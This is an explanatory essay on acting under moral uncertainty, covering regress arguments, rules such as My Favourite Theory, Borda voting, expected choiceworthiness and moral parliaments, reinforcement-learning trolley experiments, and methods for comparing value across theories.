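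Robinson replies that Heloise can ignore the creatures and rely on the angel's honesty, which is not a moral matter. Suppose a friend offers you one of two kinds of pie. One kind contains stew and the other exploding ink, but you don't know which is which. You would decide based on how often your friend plays tricks. The comparison is imperfect because your friend's character is evidence that the pie contains stew, which is what you want. The angel's honesty gives Heloise no evidence that the box contains an azzip, which is what she should want if Theory A is true. To rely on the angel, she has to act on the thought "this will be good" without knowing what is good about it, which is the kind of motive Weatherson criticizes.

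In a more ordinary case, also from Robinson, you have an urgent message for Zoe, a wiser and better person than you, who spends her Saturdays on whatever cause she judges worthiest. If relieving poverty matters most, she is probably at the homeless shelter, and if relationships matter most, she is probably helping her new neighbors move in. You have time to try only one place, so your credences in moral theories affect where you should go. Robinson thinks externalists can accommodate this by changing their definitions of moral uncertainty and of a relevant doubt, and concludes that such cases do not refute externalism.

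Podgorski thinks the externalist's best response is to accept the result. On this view, a decent person responds to suffering and not to rightness, so Heloise should be wary of both boxes. But if knowing which act is better shouldn't affect what Heloise does, it is hard to see why she should ever try to find out.

### Doubt about how to handle doubt

Even if Susan should allow for her moral doubts, she may not know how. She could average over the theories or give extra weight to the worst case, but she may be unsure which rule is correct. She would then need a rule for choosing between those rules, which she might also doubt, and so on without end. Smith's ranked precepts, maxims and counsels met the same difficulty. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project of allowing for moral doubt, and that we should stop at the first level, where there are only the true moral principles.

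Sepielli calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem" in *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. He wants morality to guide action, which it seems able to do only by telling people how to act under uncertainty, but the levels of uncertainty have no upper limit. He proposes that considering each further level is still worthwhile because it should allow an agent to rule out at least one remaining option for good. She would then be better placed than if she had ignored her doubts at that level, and with finitely many options she would eventually reach a decision. Sepielli offers this as a hope and leaves the proof for later.

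MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone is uncertain at every level. A person might doubt the rule at any given level, but it doesn't follow that she could doubt the rules at all levels at once, and most people struggle to understand what doubt at the fourth level would be. MacAskill and colleagues suggest following the rule at the first level where one has no doubts. They admit this is awkward, because someone who is 99 percent sure of a rule can't act on it and has to go up another level.

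Another option is to stop the regress with a principle that applies to everyone, whatever they believe. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, bases rationality on an agent's beliefs about the value of her options, and holds that she is justified if she does her best to act rightly given her doubts. This concedes to Weatherson that a principle can bind even people who reject it, but not that Susan must follow the true moral theory when she has no idea which theory that is.

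### When the levels converge

The economist Philip Trammell showed that an agent can sometimes get an answer even if she remains uncertain at every level. Suppose Susan divides her credence equally between an averaging rule, which values an option at its average across moral theories, and a cautious rule, which values it halfway between that average and its worst possible value. Giving the whole vial to Charlotte is worth 0 on one moral theory and 100 on the other, so the averaging rule values it at 50 and the cautious rule at 25.

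Since Susan doesn't know which rule is correct, she treats 50 and 25 as two equally likely values and applies both rules again. The new average is 37.5, and halfway between that and 25 is 31.25. She can repeat this at every level.

| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 31.25 |
| 3 | 34.38 | 32.81 |
| 4 | 33.59 | 33.20 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each time, and both values approach 33⅓. The same process gives 65⅓ for splitting the drug, while giving it all to Anne is worth 50 at every level. Susan could have stopped at the first level, because both rules already rank splitting first.

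Trammell proved that such a process gives every option a definite value if the agent has finitely many options and possibilities to consider and meets these conditions:

- She has credence in only finitely many rules, and each can evaluate every option in every situation.
- All values are on one scale that measures the sizes of differences.
- Each rule is continuous, so that a slight change in the values it starts from makes only a slight change in its result.
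- If the possible values at some level differ, the option's value lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.
- The same rule is correct at every level, so her credences in the rules stay the same.

The fourth condition makes the range of possible values shrink at each level, and continuity ensures that the range converges to a single point.

Convergence does not always work as Sepielli hoped. Suppose Susan had another option that was certain to be worth exactly 33⅓. At every finite level, the averaging rule would rank giving Charlotte the drug above this option, and the cautious rule would rank it below. Going up a level would never eliminate either option, although a short proof shows that they are equally good.

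The fourth condition excludes rules that don't compromise between an option's possible values, such as one that values every option at its worst possible value. Even a little credence in that rule can determine the result. Suppose an option has a 99 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, and the agent is 99 percent confident in averaging and 1 percent confident in the worst-case rule. The averaging rule gives 0.99 at the first level, 0.99² at the second and so on, so the value falls towards zero. After 917 levels it is below 0.0001, which implies that the agent would do better to take a guaranteed 0.0001, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept. If she also has some credence in a rule that values every option at its best possible value, the range of values never shrinks.

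The common scale matters too. In William MacAskill's example, an agent has a credence of 18/23 that option Y is better than X by 1, and 5/23 that X is better than Y by 4. She also has a credence of 18/23 in averaging these values and 5/23 in a rule that takes their square roots before averaging. Averaging favors X by 2/23, and the square-root rule favors Y by 8/23. If she multiplies both results by 11.5, she has her original problem with X and Y switched, and they will switch again at every further level. Trammell replies that she may not rescale the values separately at each level, and that the square-root rule is incoherent because its verdicts depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

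If some rules are not continuous, or the correct rule differs between levels, the range may stop shrinking at, say, 30 to 40. Taking the midpoint may not settle the matter, because the agent may doubt that proposal too. Trammell proves that the range shrinks to a point if the agent continues through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond all the whole numbers. This second theorem doesn't require continuity or the same correct rule at every level, but it still requires finitely many complete rules at each level, all of which compromise.

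An agent could doubt these conditions too, and Trammell grants that people may rarely be certain of them. His theorems replace certainty about one rule with certainty about weaker assumptions. Some such commitment is unavoidable because, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, even the advice to handle moral uncertainty however one sees fit applies to people who don't believe it.

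## Rules for choosing among rival moral theories

Susan was unsure whether to use averaging or caution, but there are other rules for acting on several moral theories at once. Some rules use only each theory's first choice, some use its whole ranking, and some also use how much better one option is than another according to the theory.

Suppose a minister must choose between no carbon tax (A), a moderate tax (B) and a high tax (C). As in a case from *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018), she knows what the tax would do. It would make people alive now poorer and future people better off, but she doesn't know how to weigh one group against the other. Theory 1 gives priority to people alive now. Theories 2 and 3 are two versions of the view that future people matter as much. The table gives her credence in each theory and assumes for now that all the scores are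 on one scale.

| Option | Theory 1 (0.45) | Theory 2 (0.35) | Theory 3 (0.20) | Probability of being best | Expected choiceworthiness | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

### Following one theory

Under My Favourite Theory, the minister should do whatever her most probable theory permits. Theory 1 is the most probable, so she should choose A. Edward Gracely proposed the rule in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more elaborate version in 2014. Many people already behave this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to live accordingly. The rule's main attraction is that the minister never has to compare the stakes under one theory with the stakes under another.

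But the stakes seem to matter. On theory 1, B is nearly as good as A, but on the other two, A is by far the worst option. The minister thinks it more likely than not that one of those two is true, yet the rule still selects A.

Ties in credence also cause trouble. MacAskill and Ord imagine John, who divides his credence equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may do anything that either view permits, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman avoid this by requiring him to follow whichever of the tied theories he has violated less recently. When an agent's favorite theory permits several options, they have her use her second favorite to choose among them.

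Deciding what counts as one theory is harder. Suppose the minister realizes that theory 1 covers two slightly different views, in which she has credences of 0.23 and 0.22. Theory 2, at 0.35, is now her favorite, so she should choose C, although she has learned nothing about the tax. Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two views as one theory only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The 98 versions agree about the choice in front of her but disagree in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories. Utilitarianism is therefore her favorite, so she must do what she is 98 percent sure is wrong.

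Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, rejects the objection based on this case. If the objection is that Tracy should do what is probably right, it relies on a rule with worse problems. If the objection is that the 98 versions obviously belong together, then there must be some proper way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. The second reply is fair, but he does not explain what that way of counting would be.

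### Following the most probable verdict

Under My Favourite Option, the rule Gustafsson has in mind, an agent should choose the option most likely to be right. The rule gives the sensible answer in Tracy's case. In the minister's case, it selects C, which has a 0.55 chance of being the best option. Splitting theory 1 in two doesn't change this result, because A's total chance of being best is still 0.45.

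The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the way she divides up the options affects the result. Suppose the high tax could start in January or July, and theory 2 slightly favors January while theory 3 slightly favors July. Then the January version of C has a 0.35 probability of being best and the July version has 0.20, so A wins with 0.45.

The rule can also make an agent's choices cyclical. In MacAskill and Ord's example, Ursula has nearly equal credences in three theories, but the minister's credences also produce a cycle.

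| Option | Theory 1 (0.45) | Theory 2 (0.35) | Theory 3 (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| X | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| W-minus | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ursula has W, and someone offers to swap it for X. X is better on theories 2 and 3, in which her combined credence is 0.55, so she accepts. She then exchanges X for Y, which she has 0.80 credence is better, and Y for W-minus, which she has 0.65 credence is better. All three theories rank W-minus below W, so she is certain she has ended up with a worse option than she started with. My Favourite Theory does not have this problem unless the favourite theory itself ranks options in a circle.

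### Theories that only rank

MacAskill and colleagues give Kant's ethics as a likely example of an ordinal theory. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. For such theories they borrow a voting method, with theories in place of voters and credences in place of numbers of votes.

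Under the Borda rule, an option gets one point from a theory for every option it beats. The agent multiplies each theory's points by her credence in that theory and adds the results. For C this is 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.1, which narrowly beats B's 1.0. B gets only one point from each theory because the rule ignores how close B comes to winning. This is a reason not to use the rule when the sizes of the gaps between options are available, but not when the theories only rank the options.

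The rule has an advantage over My Favourite Option because it uses each theory's full ranking of the options, not just its first choice. Suppose theory 3 ranked B first and C second. A would then be the option most likely to be best, at 0.45, even though the minister thinks A is more likely than not to be the worst. The Borda scores would be 0.9 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.9 for C, so she would choose B.

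However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the minister could also reject the tax and waste some public money announcing it. This is slightly worse than A on every theory. Theory 1 now ranks the options A, A with waste, B, C, and the other theories rank them C, B, A, A with waste. The scores become 1.9 for A, 0.9 for A with waste, 1.55 for B and 1.65 for C, so A wins. If she rules out the wasteful version, C wins again. This violates the condition that a permissible option should remain permissible when others are removed. When there are only two options, the Borda rule favors the one that is more likely to be better, so it would lead Ursula through the same cycle of choices.

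### Why Gustafsson changed his mind

In 2022 Gustafsson withdrew his defense of My Favourite Theory because of a problem with sequences of choices. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. She is about to read a paper with a strong new argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. Her credence in the theory it supports will rise to 0.6, and she will then have to choose between a risky option and a safe one.

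| | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option, if the argument supports theory 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Risky option, if the argument supports theory 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe option, in either case | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory requires her to take the risky option whichever theory the paper supports, because that option will always be worth 5 on her new favorite theory and the safe option 4. If theory 1 is true, the probability that the paper's argument supports it is 0.6, so always taking the risky option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option is worth 4. The figures are the same if theory 2 is true. She therefore knows before she opens the paper that following the rule is worse on both theories than always taking the safe option. This argument does not require comparing units of value between the two theories.

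Gustafsson gives a longer example in which a coin toss determines the stakes, since it may seem odd for them to depend on what the paper says. The rule still does worse on both theories. With the same credences, it scores 5.3, against 6 for always playing safe.

My Favourite Option and the Borda rule fail in the same way, and Gustafsson argues that any plausible rule that avoids comparisons between theories will too. Without comparisons, the agent can consider only that the theories disagree and that one is slightly more probable, so it is hard to see what she could do except follow the more probable one. She could make a plan before reading the paper and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then be ignoring what she had learned, and that there is no reason to give special authority to the time before she read it.

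An agent who averages over the theories avoids the trap if she always uses the same exchange rate. Suppose she counts one unit of theory 2 as k units of theory 1. She will take the risky option after an argument for theory 1 only if k is below 0.5, and after an argument for theory 2 only if k is above 2, so no value of k leads her to take it in both cases. Gustafsson concludes that averaging might be the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary. The only alternative he sees is that rationality requires certainty about morality, and he admits this isn't much help to people who are uncertain.

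### Averaging over theories

If the minister maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she chooses B, whose credence-weighted average is 8.1. No theory ranks B first, so she knows it isn't the best option, just as Jill knew the safe drug wasn't the best.

MacAskill and Ord argue that an agent should treat moral and empirical uncertainty the same way because she may not know which kind she has. Their example is Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that it is wrong to eat anything that is a person in the moral sense, but not sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it might be worth spending a lot to find out which kind she has, even if the answer didn't change her confidence that chickens are persons, which would be bizarre.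 The argument supports using one rule for both kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that this rule must be a plain average. MacAskill and Ord would accept a more cautious rule for moral uncertainty if it were also correct for empirical uncertainty.

Another worry is that averaging demands too much. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries are obliged to give much of their income to people in extreme poverty. Even someone who rejects the argument should give it some credence, and since everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, it seems that she has to give. MacAskill and Ord answer that she should also have some credence in the view that she ought to spend the money on herself and her family, so the result depends on her credence in each view and how much is at stake. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,400. They think that, by common sense,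 someone would have to pay this much even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but they are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. The stakes are therefore at least 10 times higher if Singer is right than if he is wrong, but perhaps less than 100 times higher. On these rough figures, someone with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view should give, and someone with a credence below 0.01 may keep the money.

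The most disputed assumption behind this rule is that the theories share a scale. If theory 1's scores were more than nine times as large, the minister's average would favor A, and if they were less than 0.36 times as large, it would favor C. Anywhere between those limits it favors B, so she needs only a rough comparison. A very improbable theory could also determine the choice if its scores were large enough. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) goes further and argues that, on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness isn't defined. The paper also argues that every other method of handling moral uncertainty must produce pathological results, so its objection doesn't favor any alternative to averaging. MacAskill and colleagues recommend averaging when the theories supply enough information for it, and the Borda rule when they only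 rank the options.

### An argument from Harsanyi

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining the preferences of different people. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, and Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, apply the same idea to moral theories. In Hänni and Popper's version it has three premises:

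1. Each theory's ranking of options, including gambles, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The agent's overall ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every theory ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the agent.

It follows that the agent's overall score for an option is a weighted sum of the theories' scores,

U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ,

where none of the weights c₁ to cₙ is negative.

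Suppose two gambles have the same expected score on every theory. By the third premise, each is at least as good as the other, so the agent must rank them equally. Her overall score for a gamble can therefore depend only on the theories' expected scores. By the second premise, her score for a coin toss between two options must be the average of her scores for the two options. Only a sum of the theories' scores with fixed weights satisfies both conditions.

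The theorem excludes the Borda rule but doesn't determine the weights. The minister could use her credences, which would give her expected choiceworthiness. She could also put all the weight on theory 1, which is why Hänni and Popper say My Favourite Theory passes the test. This seems to contradict Gustafsson, but it holds only while the minister's favorite theory stays the same. When Hänni and Popper extend the argument to agents who learn, each theory's weight changes in proportion to how well the theory predicted what the agent has observed. So an argument that moves her credence from 0.5 to 0.6 could never shift all the weight from one theory to the other.

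Riedener hopes the theorem will also explain what it means to compare value between theories. If we know which options are better overall, we can work out the weights from that ranking. Gustafsson replies that many different overall rankings satisfy the premises, and that choosing between them seems arbitrary. He also mentions an earlier objection, that the overall ranking is what we wanted a rule to give us.

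A critic of the argument would most likely reject its second premise. Suppose two theories are equally probable. Option X scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and option Y does the reverse, so the agent ranks them equally. The second premise then implies that tossing a coin to choose between them is no better than picking X, but someone who thinks each theory should have a share of influence will prefer the coin. Peter Diamond made a similar objection to Harsanyi's original theorem in 1967, arguing that a lottery can be fairer to people. The objection is less persuasive here because ignoring a theory isn't unfair to anyone. Kantians object to the first premise instead. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics doesn't satisfy that premise because it violates at least one of the axioms.

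### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2009 that an uncertain agent should imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and trade votes before voting, and the agent does what the parliament decides.

In the minister's case, theory 1 would have 45 of the 100 seats, and the other two would have 55 between them. If the delegates voted for their favorites, C would win and theory 1's delegates would have no influence. Bostrom and Ord therefore suppose that the delegates wrongly believe a lottery will settle the matter, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Delegates who all vote for their favorites would then expect A with a probability of 0.45 and C with a probability of 0.55, which is worth 4.5 on theory 1 and 5.5 on each of the other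 two. B is worth 9, 7 and 8 on the three theories respectively, so every delegate gains by agreeing to it.

The parliament allows for compromise without a common scale, but it is only a picture until someone says how the delegates bargain. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Hilary Greaves have studied exact versions. One of them uses John Nash's solution from game theory, which picks the option with the highest value of

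(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ,

where pᵢ is the credence in theory i and dᵢ is what the theory would get if bargaining broke down. As with Nash welfare, the units don't matter but the zero points do, so someone has to decide what happens if bargaining breaks down. The candidates include the worst outcome for each theory, doing nothing, and letting one theory chosen at random decide alone.

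Hänni and Popper object that Nash's solution treats the theories inconsistently from one decision to the next. Suppose two theories are equally probable and failed bargaining scores 0 on both. In the first decision, the options score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the two theories, and in the second they score (2, 0) and (0, 1). The solution is a fifty-fifty lottery both times. The first lottery makes sense if a unit counts the same on both theories, but the second makes sense only if a unit on theory 2 counts twice as much as a unit on theory 1.

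This inconsistency leads to a worse result than the agent could have had. The two lotteries together have an expected value of 1.5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2. If she instead followed theory 2 in the first decision and theory 1 in the second, the totals would be 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2. Delegates who bargained over both decisions at once would agree to this exchange. The parliament therefore works better when delegates bargain over many decisions together, but then what the agent should do today depends on which later decisions she can foresee.

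### Trolley problems for a learning agent

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) was an early attempt to put such rules into software. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate score from each moral theory. If the theories share a scale, one can add the scores, weighted by credence, and train the program as usual. Ecoffet and Lehman concentrated on theories that do not share a scale, and they wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the size of its scores.

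They built four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In the classic version, the agent can divert the trolley towards one bystander if it reaches a switch in time. In the "double" version, two people stand on the side track, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. In the third version, a guard protects the man, so the agent must lie to the guard before pushing him. The fourth adds a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes.

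The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory the same number of votes for a whole episode. A separate learning program for each theory casts them for or against actions, and the votes count in proportion to the credence in that theory. In the classic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track, because neither program could gain by saving votes. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the second would threaten, the programs sometimes saved votes for it, and the number of people at risk began to affect the outcome.

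In the double version of the trolley problem, pushing the man scores −1 on the utilitarian theory and −4 on the deontological one. Using the switch scores −2 and −1, and doing nothing scores −X and 0, where X is the number of people on the main track. The switch is an obvious compromise when X is large, but, apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never chose it. Training was also often unstable.

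Variance voting, the second method, rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, and then averages them, weighted by credence. It doesn't let the programs vote tactically. The variance is averaged over all the situations the agent encounters, so a theory has more influence when more than usual is at stake according to that theory. This method did respond to the number of people on the track, and it chose the switch when the two credences were fairly close.

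The weakness of rescaling appeared in the doomsday version of the trolley case. In a simplified case, ten people are on the track, and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory. Using the switch scores −1 on both theories, while doing nothing scores −10 on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the deontological one. With only these two options, rescaling makes the gap between them 2 on each theory, and the switch wins because utilitarianism is more probable. Adding doomsday, which scores −300 and −10, stretches the utilitarian scale far more than the deontological one, even though doomsday is the worst option on both theories. The gap between the original options shrinks to about 0.06 on the utilitarian theory and 0.22 on the deontological one, so the agent does nothing and lets the trolley hit ten people. The minister's Borda scores changed in much the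 same way when she added a wasteful version of A. Nash voting was not affected.

These experiments tested the voting rules more than moral judgment, since the researchers wrote the scores themselves and the worlds were tiny. Gustafsson later showed that variance voting fails in his sequential case if the agent rescales the scores using only the options currently available. Ecoffet and Lehman rescale over everything the agent encounters, so what it does about one trolley can depend on which other trolleys it might have faced. Gustafsson thinks it implausible that a choice should depend on options that are no longer available.

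Ecoffet and Lehman also kept the credences fixed during each episode and left open the question of how an agent might revise them from experience. Hänni and Popper offer one answer, which treats moral intuitions as evidence. On their account, a theory on which animals matter predicts that killing one will probably cause guilt. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 in that theory and 0.8 in one on which animals don't matter, and the theories give guilt probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. If she kills an animal and feels guilty, her credence in the first theory rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. The theories may also disagree about how often intuitions are mistaken, and the two probabilities have to reflect that disagreement.

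## Comparing what is at stake in different theories

The minister's average favored a moderate carbon tax (B) only because the three theories shared a scale. Suppose we multiply theory 2's scores by 4, so that A, B and C score 0, 28 and 40 instead of 0, 7 and 10. B's average rises to 0.45 × 9 + 0.35 × 28 + 0.20 × 8 = 15.45. C's rises to 0.35 × 40 + 0.20 × 10 = 16, so the minister should now choose the high tax (C). Yet theory 2 is the same theory as before, because it still ranks the options in the same order and B is still as good as a gamble with a 70 percent chance of C and a 30 percent chance of A.

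A moral theory's ranking of options and gambles doesn't fix the unit in which the theory measures value, just as a person's preferences don't fix a unit for their utility. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, treat comparing theories and comparing people's utilities as formally the same problem.

Hedden's case against averaging relied on this problem of intertheoretic comparisons. But people seem to make such comparisons all the time. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of James, who thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong, and Jane, who thinks it is an abomination. A skeptic could reply that James and Jane only rank the act differently, with James perhaps placing it between jaywalking and lying, and Jane between lying and murder. MacAskill and colleagues answer that rank can't explain why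 it seems reckless to order factory-farmed chicken when one is fairly unsure whether animals have rights. That judgment depends on how much worse the act would be if animals do have rights. So some comparisons seem obvious, even if others are impossible, but it is hard to say what makes the obvious ones true.

### Values that theories share

If you are unsure whether only welfare matters or beauty matters too, it is natural to assume that a unit of welfare is worth the same under both theories. This puts the theories on one scale. Tarsney defends an approach of this kind, in which the content of the theories determines how to compare them.

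Matching two theories wherever they agree about the relative sizes of some gaps in value can give conflicting exchange rates between their units. Consider utilitarianism and a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length in years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. The two theories agree that saving both is twice as good as saving one. Saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one, so one prioritarian unit seems to equal nine utilitarian units. If Annie and Betty were 64, the theories would still agree that saving both is twice as good, but the gains from saving one would be 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit would equal about 16.5 utilitarian units. Sepielli once proposed matching theories this way but gave up the idea because of such cases.

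Comparing theories by the values they share can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose one theory values pleasure and knowledge equally, another values knowledge and beauty equally, and a third values beauty twice as much as pleasure. If each value counts the same on every theory that includes it, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that values count the same only by default, and that someone considering these three theories must have some belief that explains why a value is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this answer assumes the comparisons that the skeptic doubts.

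Comparing stakes is even harder in population ethics. Total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism agree about a world with only one person, so we could match their units there. Hedden gives the example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the policy gains 6 billion units on the total view and loses half a unit on the average view, so the agent should adopt it unless her credence in the average view is above roughly 99.99999999 percent. If we match the theories at a population of 10^100 instead, the average view determines almost every real choice. Utilitarianism and Kant's ethics may have no value in common from which to start a comparison.

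### One scale for every theory

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to treat choiceworthiness as a real quantity, like mass. Philosophers disagree about whether an object has a mass in itself or only stands in relations such as "heavier than". If objects have mass in themselves, a world where everything is twice as massive would be a different world, even though all the relations would be the same. Likewise, if each option has a degree of choiceworthiness in itself, two theories can rank every option and gamble identically and still differ in how much is at stake.

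Their argument that such theories are possible starts with a woman who thinks that the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers. Suppose a unit of welfare counts 10 for a friend and 1 for a stranger. She then comes to believe, as utilitarianism holds, that everyone counts equally. She might decide that her friendships never added any moral value, so everyone counts 1, or that she should treat all people as kin, so everyone counts 10. The two views agree about every choice, but she might reasonably feel disappointed by the first and feel a new sense of connection with the second. If she is also considering a rival theory, utilitarianism should have ten times as much weight against it in the second case as in the first.

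On this account, "utilitarianism" names an infinite family of theories with different units, and an uncertain agent has to divide her credence among them. C has the highest average score for the minister once theory 2's scores are more than about 3.5 times as large as in the original table. If she thinks multipliers of 1 and 4 are equally likely, the average multiplier is 2.5 and B wins by 11.78 to 10.75. But if she gives a credence of 0.9 to a multiplier of 1 and 0.1 to a multiplier of 100, the average is 10.9 and C wins, so a small credence in very large units can outweigh everything else she believes about the scale.

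The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts. The numbers may be only a convenient way to represent a ranking of risky options, in which case they don't measure any property. And if two theories agree about every possible choice, it is hard to see what evidence could favor one over the other. MacAskill and colleagues recommend using the usual methods of ethics, such as consulting intuitions about cases. In the woman's example, they expect most of her credence to go to one of the two views she considered, and little to a view on which strangers matter a million times more than she used to think. That is sensible advice for someone revising her own opinions, but it gives the minister little help with three theories she has never held.

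### Giving each theory an equal say

Another approach rescales every theory by a rule that uses only the pattern of its scores. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 treating the best available option in each decision as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. In the minister's original table, every theory's scores already run from 0 to 10, so B still wins. If someone multiplies theory 2's scores by 4, Lockhart's rule divides them by 4, which restores the original scores.

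Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for equalizing the variance instead, as Ecoffet and Lehman did in their trolley experiments. This means dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Theory 1's scores of 10, 9 and 0 have a mean of 6.33. With equal weight on the three options, the variance is (3.67² + 2.67² + 6.33²) / 3 = 20.2, and the standard deviation is about 4.50. The standard deviations for theories 2 and 3 are about 4.19 and 4.32.

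| Option | Theory 1, rescaled | Theory 2, rescaled | Theory 3, rescaled | Average weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.22 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.85 | 1.86 |
| C | 0 | 2.39 | 2.31 | 1.30 |

B wins again. Multiplying theory 2's scores by 4 would also multiply their standard deviation by 4, so the rescaled scores would stay the same.

The two rules can differ greatly when a theory has extreme scores. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.01 in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 0.99 in a version of utilitarianism with limits, where nothing is better than saving 10 billion lives and nothing is worse than forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If we equalize ranges over all possible options, one lie counts for as much as the full range between those limits, or 20 billion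 units if each life counts as one. For a family of four, the expected loss from lying is 0.01 × 20 billion and the expected gain is 0.99 × 4, so she would tell the murderer the truth.

Equalizing variance reduces this effect because variance depends on all the scores. Suppose there are 100 options. The absolutist theory gives 0 to half of them and 1 to the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The other theory gives 100 to one option, −100 to another and 0 to the remaining 98, so its standard deviation is about 14. The absolutist's gap between right and wrong equals 200 units of the other theory if the two theories are scaled to have equal ranges, but only about 28 if they are scaled to have equal variances.

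A more formal argument for variance starts from the fact that a theory has no influence on a decision if it gives every option the same score. We can therefore measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. If we treat the scores as coordinates of a point, that distance is proportional to the standard deviation. MacAskill and colleagues give a second argument, based on the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how an agent will divide her credence among theories. A slight increase in her credence in any theory should then raise the expected value of her choice, as measured by that theory, by the same amount. This holds only if the theories are given equal variance.

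If ignoring a theory isn't unfair to anyone, it is unclear why theories should have an equal say. Equalizing can also distort comparisons that seem clear. Take two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. Suppose the only possible outcomes are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. The natural scores are 0, 100 and 100 on the first version and 0, 100 and 500 on the second. Making the ranges equal would divide the second set by 5, so a human life would count for only a fifth as much on the version that includes animals. Making the variances equal would divide it by about 4.6. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use variance only to make decisions when there is no fact about how two theories compare.

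### Which options to count

Gustafsson's sequential case counts against rescaling the variance separately for each decision. Sepielli had earlier made a similar objection to Lockhart's rule. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and chooses one option on Monday and another on Tuesday.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, option P | 3 | 0 |
| Monday, option Q | 0 | 2 |
| Monday, option R | −27 | 0 |
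| Tuesday, option S | 2 | 0 |
| Tuesday, option T | 0 | 3 |
| Tuesday, option U | 0 | −27 |

On Monday, the terrible option R makes theory 1's range 30, so the gap of 3 between P and Q counts for only a tenth of it. On theory 2, the gap between P and Q is the whole range, so the agent chooses Q. On Tuesday the two theories' positions are reversed, and she chooses S. Her total is 2 on each theory, although P and T would have given her 3 on each. Equalizing the variance separately for each day leads to the same choices.

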